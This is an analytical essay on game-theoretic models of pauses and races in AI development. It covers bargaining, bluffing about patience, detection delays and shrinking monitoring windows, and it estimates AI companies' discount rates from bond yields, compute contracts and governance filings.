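Freezing development during the talks would remove much of the danger but also reduce the pressure to reach an agreement. In Fearon's example, cutting the yearly cost of non-cooperation from 5 to 1 for both sides lengthens the average standoff from one year to five. The freeze may still be worthwhile if it holds, since five years of negotiation without a race would be safer than one year with a race. However, a side that gains from the freeze itself would have little reason to agree to anything more permanent.

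Deadlines help only if the negotiators believe in them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, the key concessions came just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. Deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves have mostly had no effect. An expected breakthrough in AI would make a poor deadline because nobody knows its date, and a developer that thinks it will reach the breakthrough first may prefer to let the talks end without an agreement.

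A one-year pause should be easier to negotiate than a permanent system of limits. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last for less time, since there is less to win by holding out. But a short pause would also be harder to enforce, because neither side has much future cooperation to lose as the end approaches. An option to renew would restore some of the incentive to comply, but would require another round of bargaining.

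When several developers negotiate, each risks being excluded from the agreement. Fearon points out that a state that holds out runs the risk that the others will reach an agreement without it, and that this risk acts like a higher discount rate. During the negotiations over the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area when talks with Britain stalled. Exclusion from a pause is hardly a threat by itself, since the excluded developer could race while the others held back. To make it one, the members would have to deny that developer something it needs, such as advanced chips or access to their markets.

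Developers may see a benefit in a pause even if they do not seriously negotiate one. In Fearon's model, states that cannot monitor each other either avoid bargaining or sign vague commitments. The White House Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, which is consistent with the model, although its weakness may have other causes.

### Pretending to be impatient

If impatient developers get better terms, a patient one has a reason to pretend to be impatient. In the first table above, a rival with a discount factor of 0.8 would get 29 percent of the market. If it could convince the other firm that its discount factor was 0.4, it would get 60 percent and then have no difficulty keeping the agreement. A company could claim that its investors would not tolerate a slowdown without generous compensation, and a government could say the same about its voters.

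The same rival could also gain by pretending to be patient. If it passed for a firm with a discount factor of 0.9, it would get 47 percent, because the other firm would expect it to wait for a good offer. A negotiator might try both bluffs, claiming that it can wait to sign but is too impatient to resist cheating on a bad deal. These claims are hard to reconcile if they are about the same discount rate.

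A rival can exaggerate the market share it needs only up to a point. The first firm needs 10 percent of the market to comply, so a rival that claimed to need more than 90 percent would make an agreement impossible. The limit is much lower when the first firm is also fairly impatient. With a discount factor of 0.6, the first firm needs 40 percent and would walk away from a rival that credibly claimed to need more than 60 percent.

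A side could also make itself impatient. A company might borrow heavily or give more power to investors who want quick returns, so that it really does need better terms. *Evolution of Impatience* studies how impatience could spread because it brings such bargaining advantages. In one situation it describes, a player is too impatient to give a gift, and the other does not retaliate because it treats the refusal as a commitment. Real impatience would be worse for an AI agreement than a bluff, since a developer that only pretends to be tempted to break it will still comply if its partner refuses to offer better terms.

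The patient side can reduce both incentives by making cheating easier to detect. In the cartel model, if a violation goes unanswered for two years, a firm that raises its apparent discount rate from 20 to 50 percent a year increases the share it needs from 33 to 63 percent. If the response comes within a month, the share rises only from 2 to 4 percent, far below what either a patient or an impatient firm would get by bargaining. Appearing more impatient would then reduce the firm's share, because the other firm would see only that it was in a hurry to settle.

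## Uncertainty about a rival's patience and late detection of violations

Most of the models so far assume that each side knows how patient the other is and sees at once when the other speeds up. Neither assumption is likely to hold in AI development. Outsiders can only guess at a company's discount rate, and a company may work on a model for months before releasing it. Either uncertainty about a rival's patience or late detection of violations can undo an agreement between rivals who would otherwise be patient enough to keep it.

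### Patient rivals who doubt each other

In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, Maor and Solan (2018) study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows only its own discount factor. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3 per round, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player either follows a grim trigger strategy from the start or always defects. If the discount factors were public, the players could cooperate whenever both were at least 1/3.

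When they are private, cooperating in the first round is a gamble. Against a defector, it costs the player 1 in that round, and both defect from then on. Against a cooperator, the player forgoes 1 now (3 instead of 4) but gains 2 in every later round. If q is the probability that the rival cooperates, the gamble pays off for a player with discount factor δ when

q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ)

The required probability is 75 percent at a discount factor of 0.4, 50 percent at 0.5 and 17 percent at 0.75. A more patient player needs less trust in its rival because it gains more if the rival does cooperate.

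Maor and Solan prove that grim trigger is an equilibrium exactly when every player who is supposed to cooperate has a discount factor of at least 1/3 and believes the rival will cooperate with at least this probability. Any player who is supposed to defect must believe the rival will cooperate with no more than this probability, or they would rather cooperate too.

Two patient developers may still fail to cooperate if one doubts the other's patience. Suppose A and B both have a discount factor of 0.75, and A knows that B is patient, but B thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A is impatient and will always defect. B therefore gives A at most a 10 percent chance of cooperating. B needs that chance to be at least 17 percent to cooperate, so it defects. A foresees this and defects too, even though it knows B is patient. If B thought the chance that A was impatient was only 80 percent, they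 could cooperate. They would also fail to cooperate if B had no doubts about A but A wrongly thought it did. Each side has to believe that the other is patient, that the other believes the same of it, and so on without end.

Whether rivals cooperate can depend on what they expect of each other, even when they agree on the odds of each discount factor. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player's discount factor is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In one equilibrium, players with 0.5 or more cooperate, so both players cooperate 44 percent of the time. In another, only players with 0.75 cooperate, so both cooperate 11 percent of the time. A player with 0.5 will cooperate only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do so, which requires it to expect other players with 0.5 to cooperate. Talking beforehand or using a mediator could help the players settle on the better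 equilibrium.

When the players in this game are almost certain of each other's discount factors, they can cooperate in nearly the same cases as when they know them. But this depends on how much a player loses by cooperating with a rival that defects. If that loss were 3 instead of 1, the player with a discount factor of 0.75 would need a 38 percent chance that its rival will cooperate, rather than 17 percent, before cooperating itself. A developer that paused while its rival raced could lose far more than one round's profit.

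### Why a rival might pretend to be patient

In Maor and Solan's game, a player learns from the first round which strategy the rival is following. The player would learn less if the temptation to cheat varied over time, because the rival could cooperate while temptation was low and cheat when it rose. Parilina and Tampieri (2022), in *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion*, analyse this problem for two firms that collude without an explicit agreement.

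In their numerical example, each firm earns 1 per period if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1.4 in a quiet period or 2 in a tempting one, such as a boom in demand, and the other loses 0.3. Each period has a 70 percent chance of being quiet. A firm with a discount factor of at least 0.5 is willing to cooperate in every period. A "mildly patient" firm, with a discount factor between 0.36 and 0.5, is willing to cooperate only in quiet periods. A firm with a discount factor below 0.36 never cooperates.

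The mildly patient firm would like its rival to think it is patient. Suppose its discount factor is 0.45. If both firms openly agree to cooperate only in quiet periods, it can expect profits worth 1.27 in today's terms. If it passes for a patient firm, its rival cooperates in every period, and it can cheat the first time a tempting one comes along. That is worth 1.90. The deception is very costly for a patient rival with a discount factor of 0.9, whose expected profits fall from 7.0 under the limited agreement to 1.65. (These four values are calculated here from the example's payoffs.)

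The more likely a firm is to be patient, the more its rival gains by imitating a patient firm, so a strong belief in patience can hinder cooperation. Parilina and Tampieri first let the firms learn about each other for only one period, a quiet one. Cooperating then reveals a firm as patient only if each firm initially gives its rival between a 3 and a 39 percent chance of being patient. At higher probabilities, mildly patient firms would cooperate too. If the combined chance that a rival is patient or mildly patient is at least 63 percent, there is another equilibrium in which both types cooperate in the first period. After that, even two patient firms cooperate only in quiet periods, because neither can rule out that the other is just mildly patient. This result depends partly on the assumption that firms play safe when they can't tell which type their rival is.

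If the firms can keep learning, imitation delays full cooperation but does not prevent it. A mildly patient firm that cooperates in quiet periods reveals itself in the first tempting one, which takes 3.3 periods to arrive on average in the example. For AI developers, this suggests that a year of restraint is weak evidence of patience if nobody had much to gain by racing. Restraint by a company that was close to a breakthrough, or badly needed a large contract, would be much stronger evidence.

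### The longest delay an agreement can survive

A developer that knows its rival's discount rate may still be slow to notice that the rival has sped up. In an extension of their model of pacing, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability stays hidden for a time L, until the firm deploys it. The capability earns profits or creates danger only once it is deployed. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race unseen for a time L before its rival responds. During that time the violator advances at speed 1 while its rival advances at the speed of safety, g, so the violator builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps once both firms are racing.

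The value of cheating, relative to the firm's profits at the start, is

B(L) = ∫ exp(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds, from s = 0 to L,
  + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ exp(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds, from s = L to infinity

As before, α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them, and Λ(s) is the accumulated hazard. The top line covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the bottom line covers the race that follows, in which the lead raises the cheater's profits. Cheating becomes more valuable as L grows, while pacing is worth P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)) whatever the value of L. The longest delay at which the agreement can hold, L*, is the one that makes cheating and pacing equally valuable.

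This limit applies at intermediate levels of danger, provided the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff of (1 − g)α. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no agreement lasts, however short the delay. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never noticed.

Fudenberg and Koh use a common discount rate and give no numerical value for L*, but it is easy to calculate when the hazard is the same at every distance above the safety threshold. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a hazard of 0.6, setting B(L) equal to P(0) gives

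L* = ln[1.25(r − 0.5)/(r − 0.4)] / (r − 0.9)

With a time unit of ten years, as before, the hazard is 6 percent a year. The table also includes a slightly more dangerous race.

| Discount rate per year | L* if the hazard is 6% a year | L* if the hazard is 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 months | 39 months |
| 30% | 11 months | 24 months |
| 60% | 5 months | 11 months |

When detection is late, patience affects the choice between racing and pacing, because cheating brings gains early and losses later. It made no difference with immediate detection and a constant hazard. At a hazard of 6 percent, a cheating firm's expected profits grow by 4 percent a year relative to those from pacing while the rival is unaware, then shrink by 1 percent a year. If detection takes a year, the firm's expected profits are higher than those from pacing for five years and lower after that. A firm with a discount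 rate of 60 percent gives so little weight to profits after year five that it cheats, while a firm with a rate of 20 percent gives them enough weight to keep pacing.

When the two firms have different discount rates, each compares B(L) with P(0) at its own rate. The threat to race after a violation remains credible, because Fudenberg and Koh's argument for it does not involve the discount rate. An agreement between firms with rates of 20 and 60 percent therefore fails if new capabilities stay hidden for more than five months, whereas two firms with the lower rate could sustain an agreement with a delay of up to 17 months. If the same inspection rules apply to both firms, inspections have to be fast enough to deter the less patient one.

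The rules could also set a different deadline for checking each firm. A firm's temptation to cheat depends on how long its own progress stays hidden, so the impatient firm's progress would need to be checked within five months and the patient firm's only within 17. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a firm could report its progress before deployment. In this model, a patient firm that discloses its progress removes only its own opportunity to cheat, so the agreement still depends on seeing what the impatient firm is doing.

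### Stopping first and hoping the rival follows

Delayed detection has a different effect if firms can stop development for good. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that decide only when to stop, and considers a case where a rival learns of a stop after a random delay. Until the rival learns of it, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues because the rival is still developing.

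They work out an example in which the danger is high enough that each firm wants to stop as soon as it knows that the other has. If detection is too slow, neither firm will stop first, and a race that ends in certain disaster becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together is one as well. The longest average delay at which a firm would still stop first is

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where λ is the hazard. With the paper's values of λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this is 1.5/r, or one and a half planning horizons. If the time unit is a year, a firm with a discount rate of 10 percent would stop first even if its rival took 15 years on average to notice. The delay can be this long because the race is so dangerous, with disaster arriving after one year on average.

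With fast detection, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first. This standoff is short because the second firm to stop gains only a little progress before it learns that its rival has stopped. As the average detection delay falls, the expected overshoot past the point where both should have stopped shrinks roughly in proportion.

Doubt about the rival is more harmful than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. With an average delay of two years and a discount rate of 10 percent, their formulas give these results:

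| Probability that the rival is willing to stop | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or never stop |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is possible, and an endless race between two willing firms is unlikely |

In the middle range, a firm will stop at an agreed moment but will not stop first. Above 17 percent, it will stop first if its rival seems too likely to keep racing, which limits how often two willing firms can race forever. If each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be willing, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent.

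Faster detection can help or hurt. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and this undermines a plan to stop together. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. If the average detection delay is about 30 months, they can stop together. If it is between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 7 months, stopping becomes possible again because each firm is prepared to go first. A small improvement in transparency could therefore make matters worse when trust is low.

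The paper gives both firms the same discount rate. Applying its formulas at other rates shows what each firm would require:

| Discount rate | Longest average delay for stopping first, if the rival is certainly willing | Trust needed to stop together (two-year delay) | Trust needed to stop first (two-year delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 years | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 15 years | 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 7.5 years | 15% | 33% |

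A plan to stop together depends on the less patient firm because it needs both, but either firm can stop first on its own. If firms with discount rates of 5 and 20 percent each give the other a 20 percent chance of being willing to stop, the more patient one will stop first rather than race forever, and a willing rival will follow when it finds out. One patient firm can therefore end this race, although in the model of pacing one impatient firm is enough to start a race. The difference comes from assuming that stopping is permanent and that the danger always outweighs the gain from continuing alone, since a rival that preferred to continue would take the lead.

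### A response window that shrinks

So far, the acceptable delay has been assumed to stay the same throughout an agreement. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that it would shrink during a pause in AI development because the supply of computing power would keep growing. A country that secretly resumed development late in the pause would have more computing power than if it had resumed earlier.

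Gan models a 36-month pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower relies heavily on ideas that spread from the leader, and has fewer of them to absorb as the gap closes. After a year of the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months, and after two years it would take 5.7, although the visible gap has not changed.

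This catch-up time, less any time the leader needs to restart its own programme, is the window in which a discovery is still useful. Suppose that monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month when a country is cheating. The chance of catching it within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1, and a breakout that goes unanswered 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating does not pay if

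3.2 e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to mw ≥ 0.383. Monitoring also costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.056. The agreement is therefore possible only while the window is at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Will both countries pay? |
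|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The window becomes too short at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause. If responding takes two months, this happens at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin even if monitoring costs stayed at the baseline.

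These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The game treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss, although the leader in Gan's simulation would still finish first after restarting. In the underlying scenario, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, and at that level of danger the leader would at first rather tolerate a breakout than restart. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Monitoring just good enough to deter cheating would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, so it offers little protection against a country that cheats anyway.

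The countries in the main game do not discount the future. They make one round of decisions and receive all their payoffs at the end. A discount rate of 0.25 percent a month appears only in a separate calculation of how fast the leader should develop without an agreement. Gan notes that with discounting, being caught late would hurt a cheating country less, so deterrence would require more monitoring.

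This effect is modest because the window lasts only months, which leaves little time for discounting to matter. If a higher discount rate only makes being caught later count for less, and the four payoffs stay the same, the agreement ends around month 18 for a follower with a discount rate of 5 percent a year, month 17 at 20 percent and month 13 at 50 percent.

Patience could have a larger effect through the payoffs, and in the opposite direction. If the follower is patient enough to value survival and strategic control twice as highly as the leader does, and its costs stay the same, it is more tempted to break out. Deterring a breakout then takes more monitoring, but the leader will pay no more than before, so the agreement ends at about month 4 instead of month 18.9. It could last until about month 13 if the follower also paid part of the leader's monitoring costs. If the leader is the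 more patient one, the end date does not change, because the follower's shrinking window still sets the limit.

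## Estimating the planning horizons of AI companies

In the models described so far, the results often depend heavily on whether a company discounts the future at 5, 20 or 60 percent a year. Nobody can observe that rate directly. Researchers can estimate it from its components or try to infer it from the company's behavior, but for AI companies both methods leave a wide range of plausible rates.

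### Adding up the parts

A company's effective discount rate is the sum of four parts:

r = k + m + h + c

The cost of capital, k, is the return that the company's lenders and shareholders require. Managers often add a premium, m, to this when deciding which projects to fund. The other two parts are hazard rates. The rate h covers events that would end the decision-makers' stake in the company, such as bankruptcy or a takeover, and c covers a catastrophe that the company could do nothing to prevent.

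The cost of capital is an average of the cost of debt and the cost of equity, weighted by how much of each the company uses. The cost of debt is measured after tax because companies can deduct interest. Suppose a company pays tax at 20 percent and gets a fifth of its capital from debt at 8.5 percent interest and the rest from shareholders who require a 14 percent return. Its cost of capital is 0.2 × 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 14, or about 12.6 percent.

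People usually state the remaining risks as a chance over several years. A chance P over T years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of −ln(1 − P)/T. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years therefore adds −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05 percentage points a year, to the discount rate. Expecting extinction makes a company less patient, as in Growiec and Prettner's model, but a 10 percent chance has only a modest effect. It shortens the planning horizon from 20 years to 16.5 for a company that would otherwise discount at 5 percent, and from 5 years to 4.8 for one that would discount at 20 percent. A 50 percent chance within ten years would add 6.9 points.

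Modellers can easily count the risk of a catastrophe twice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, for instance, a disaster hazard already cuts off future profits, so the discount rate should exclude it. Suppose a company expects an income of 100 a year, discounts at 10 percent for other reasons and faces a 5 percent annual risk of disaster. The income is worth 100/0.15, or 667, and removing the risk would raise its value by 50 percent. A modeller who also includes the disaster risk in the discount rate gets 100/0.20, or 500, and calculates that removing the model's hazard would raise the value by only 33 percent. The mistake makes the company seem less patient and less willing to pay for safety than it is.

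Bankruptcy raises a similar problem, because lenders already charge more to a company that might not repay them. A takeover matters more to managers than to shareholders, because shareholders receive a price that reflects future profits, while managers may lose their jobs. Companies also quote rates that include inflation, so a modeller whose payoffs exclude it should subtract two or three percentage points.

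### Why racing does not reveal impatience

A patient company may race toward a dangerous technology if it expects to lose by slowing down, so racing alone does not show that a company cares little about the future.

Suppose that pausing for a year costs a company 10 now. If its rival pauses too, the company gains a safer future worth 40 in ten years. If the rival keeps racing, the pause achieves nothing. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the gain is worth 24 today, so the company pauses only if it thinks its rival is at least 41 percent likely to do the same. At 20 percent, the gain is worth 5.4, and the company races even if it is sure that the rival would pause. An observer who sees a company racing cannot tell whether it is impatient or is patient but thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that its rival would pause.

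This is an example of an identification problem, in which different explanations fit the same data equally well. Econometricians study it with dynamic discrete choice models. In each period, a decision-maker chooses from a few options, and part of each payoff is random and hidden from the researcher. With a standard assumption about the random part, the odds of racing rather than pacing satisfy

ln(P_race / P_pace) = (u_race − u_pace) + δ(F_race − F_pace)

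where u is today's payoff from each option, F is the expected value of what follows, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose a company races in 73 percent of periods, which makes the left side equal to 1, and racing lowers the value of its future by 2. A discount factor of 0.9 fits these odds if racing brings an extra 2.8 today. A discount factor of 0.5 fits if it brings an extra 2, and a company that ignores the future entirely fits if it brings 1.

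Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that for every discount factor from 0 up to 1, some set of payoffs explains the observed choices perfectly. Abbring and Daljord restate the result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) and note that researchers usually respond by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95.

To estimate a company's discount factor, δ, a researcher needs an exclusion restriction. This means finding two situations in which today's payoffs are the same, or differ by a known amount, but expected future payoffs are different. Subtracting the equation for one situation from the equation for the other removes today's unknown payoffs. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from expected future payoffs, and its size depends on δ.

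Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance. In the data they describe, patients paid 25 percent of their drug costs while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. A patient who looked ahead would start cutting back before reaching the $2,510 limit if it was close and the year was not over, while a patient who ignored the future would change nothing until reaching it. The restriction is that a given drug is equally useful to the patient whether spending is close to the limit or further below it.

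Even then, more than one discount factor may fit the data. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices. A person may make the same choice whether they care a little about a large future difference or a lot about a small one, and the size of the difference itself depends on δ. The ambiguity disappears in some simpler problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good. If people also give extra weight to the present over all later dates, a researcher has two discount factors to estimate and needs at least two restrictions, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

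One of Anthropic's contracts comes close to testing the company's discount rate. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can cover up to $42 billion of the fees with notes instead of cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry interest of 9 percent a year, which is added to the debt each quarter. Anthropic gets the same chips either way, so the choice is between paying now and paying more later. If nothing else differed, a company with a continuous discount rate above 8.9 percent would use the notes, and a more patient one would pay cash. But the notes can convert into shares, which changes their real cost, and even a patient company might keep its cash in case of a bad year.

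A similar test for racing would need an event that changed the future payoffs from racing but not today's. A law passed now that made developers liable for damage from 2030 onward would probably not meet this condition. A patient company would respond to it sooner than an impatient one, but its rivals would probably respond too, which would change today's payoffs. There are also only a handful of leading developers, each making a few large decisions, so a statistical estimate would be weak even with a suitable event.

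### What rates large companies use

A more direct approach is to ask managers. Companies often choose investments by setting a hurdle rate, the lowest return they will accept from a new project. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected these rates from conference calls in which listed companies discussed their plans with investors between 2002 and 2021. Research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs, with at least two people reading each one, and recorded a discount rate only when a manager stated a required return. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent.

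| | Average | Observations | Companies | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 15.7% | 2,728 | 1,284 | 6 years |
| Cost of capital, as companies perceive it | 8.4% | 2,673 | 1,303 | 12 years |

The gap of more than 7 points overstates managers' impatience, because many companies leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. In a later summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), Gormsen and Huber put the average gap at 3 points. Adding this to the average cost of capital gives a discount rate of about 11 percent and a horizon of roughly nine years. In the United States, the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

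These rates seem to guide investment decisions. Gormsen and Huber find that when the gap between a company's discount rate and its cost of capital widens by one percentage point, its investment rate over the next year is 0.8 percentage points lower. The rates also change slowly. A change in the cost of capital has no effect on the discount rate within two years, on average, and after three to four years the discount rate has moved by only a quarter as much. Some managers say that a stable hurdle rate stops them from expanding for its own sake when money is cheap.

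Earlier surveys also found high hurdle rates. Poterba and Summers surveyed chief executives in the 1990s and were puzzled by how far the rates exceeded the cost of capital. Other surveys differed on how often companies revised their rates. In one, 48 percent of companies had changed their rate between 2000 and 2003, while in another, published in 2022, 41 percent reported no change of at least one percentage point in ten years. Gormsen and Huber follow the same companies over time, which most surveys could not do.

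Their results are only a starting point for AI companies, because the sample consists of large listed companies, most of them in businesses with longer records. Financial constraints and unusual risks tend to widen the gap, and both seem likely at a young AI developer, but companies facing strong competition tend to have narrower gaps. Heavy spending does not show that a company has a low discount rate, because a company with a 20 percent rate would still build a data centre that it expected to return 40 percent.

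### What lenders charge AI companies

Borrowing terms give firmer evidence for one part of the rate. In June 2026, investors financed $35 billion of chips for Anthropic to use. Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, which paid 5.75 percent. Holders of about $4.4 billion of junior debt depended on Anthropic's own ability to pay, and that debt yielded around 8.5 percent, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times.

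The difference of 2.75 points gives a rough upper limit on how likely lenders thought Anthropic was to default. If they expected to lose everything in a default, the extra yield would cover a 2.75 percent chance of default each year. If they expected to recover half their money, it would cover a 5.5 percent chance. Their true estimate was probably lower, since lenders also want compensation for bearing risk and for holding debt that is hard to sell. The 8.5 percent already includes this risk of default.

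Kroll Bond Rating Agency rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. The agency did not receive figures for free cash flow and relied on a risk score instead of a full financial model, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). In November, managers of large bond funds expected the main agencies to rate Anthropic in the BB range, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a yield of over 10% on a later chip deal, but it relies on a social media post.

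These yields suggest a shorter horizon than the 8.4 percent average in Gormsen and Huber's data does, especially since shareholders normally require higher returns than lenders. The yields may partly reflect Anthropic's short history and unusual contracts rather than anything about its managers. A company can also pay a high rate on one loan without using it to judge every project.

OpenAI's position may be similar. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers for both companies were pressing for investment-grade ratings. A good rating would lower the cost of long-term debt and so lengthen a company's planning horizon, but any company would like cheaper debt, however patient it is.

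xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which has better access to credit. SpaceX pledged to maintain an investment-grade rating, received one from all three main agencies and sold $25 billion of bonds in June, as 董 (2026) describes in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*. The bonds then fell in price, which means that buyers soon wanted a higher return. The rating points to a longer horizon for the parent company, but it also reflects the rocket and satellite businesses, so it shows little about how patient SpaceX is with AI.

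Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams rely on parent companies with large businesses. A bad year is therefore less likely to force either of them to stop, but a parent can still close an unprofitable project at any time.

Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates, because the same price could come from patient investors with modest expectations or impatient ones who expect rapid growth. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated the ten-year return to someone who bought Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that after the coming year the company's revenue grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. The return was 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year if revenue in the coming year was $82 billion, and 11.4 to 13.9 percent if it was $193 billion. A US Treasury bond paid about 5 percent.

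### Computing contracts that run to 2045

Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed to sell shares to the public, discloses obligations that last for decades. A November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Radar Digital reports that contracts worth $186.2 billion depend on conditions or include termination rights.

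A company planning twenty years ahead might make these commitments, but so might an impatient one, because it would put a low present value on the later payments. If the $449 billion due after 2030 is spread evenly over the following fifteen years, its present value in September 2026 was about $256 billion at a discount rate of 5 percent and only $61 billion at 20 percent. The company also receives the computing power over those years, so it is not making a large sacrifice now for a distant reward.

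Competition could explain the contracts too. Amodei has said that Anthropic must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring, and that a shortage could send customers to competitors. He also said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. This caution is better evidence of a long horizon than the contracts are, since a company that cared only about the next two years would have less reason to guard against failing later. But lenders and suppliers might also demand such caution.

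The contracts may also shorten the company's horizon. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, largely regardless of how much capacity it uses, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The company had $146.6 billion of cash and available credit at that point, and later raised $119.5 billion by selling shares. It could therefore survive a poor year, but a slowdown that reduced revenue for several years would be expensive because the payments would still be due.

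Some of Anthropic's funding also rewards quick results. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. A manager who must meet a target to unlock money has a reason to favour early revenue, even if both manager and investor are patient. Google may simply want the targets as protection in case Anthropic's forecasts prove too optimistic.

### Governance and control

Public shareholders can shorten a company's horizon if they vote out managers who give up current profits for later ones. Anthropic's structure makes this difficult. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

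Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The share has no economic value, so they keep control even if they sell or give away most of their ordinary shares. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

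The founders lose the special share once the group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If each founder independently had a 5 percent chance of leaving each year, this would take about 22 years on average. At 10 percent, it would take about 11. The structure therefore removes most of the takeover risk from the founders' discount rate for at least the next decade.

These arrangements point to a long horizon, but founders may also want control for its own sake. Unequal voting rights are common, too. According to data that Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta similarly protects him from impatient shareholders. In all these cases, the controlling founders can act on their own time preferences, whatever those are.

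The duty to the public could even raise Anthropic's cost of capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called this duty a bigger commitment than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and suggested that it might lead some investors to mark down the stock. A markdown would raise the company's discount rate if investors required a higher return, but not if they only expected lower profits.

A company can also discount profits and human lives at different rates. A founder who wants humanity to survive may put almost as much weight on a disaster in 2046 as on one in 2027, while still expecting a new data centre to pay for itself within five years. The company's hurdle rate would then be a poor guide to how it would respond to long-term danger.

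### Promises about safety

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same filing as keeping to Amodei's position of admitting outside evaluators but not slowing down alone. Admitting evaluators has drawbacks now and benefits later, which suggests a long horizon, although it may also reassure customers and regulators. In the two-rate version of the pacing model, even a very patient firm races if its rival will not stop, so refusing to slow down alone does not necessarily indicate a short horizon.

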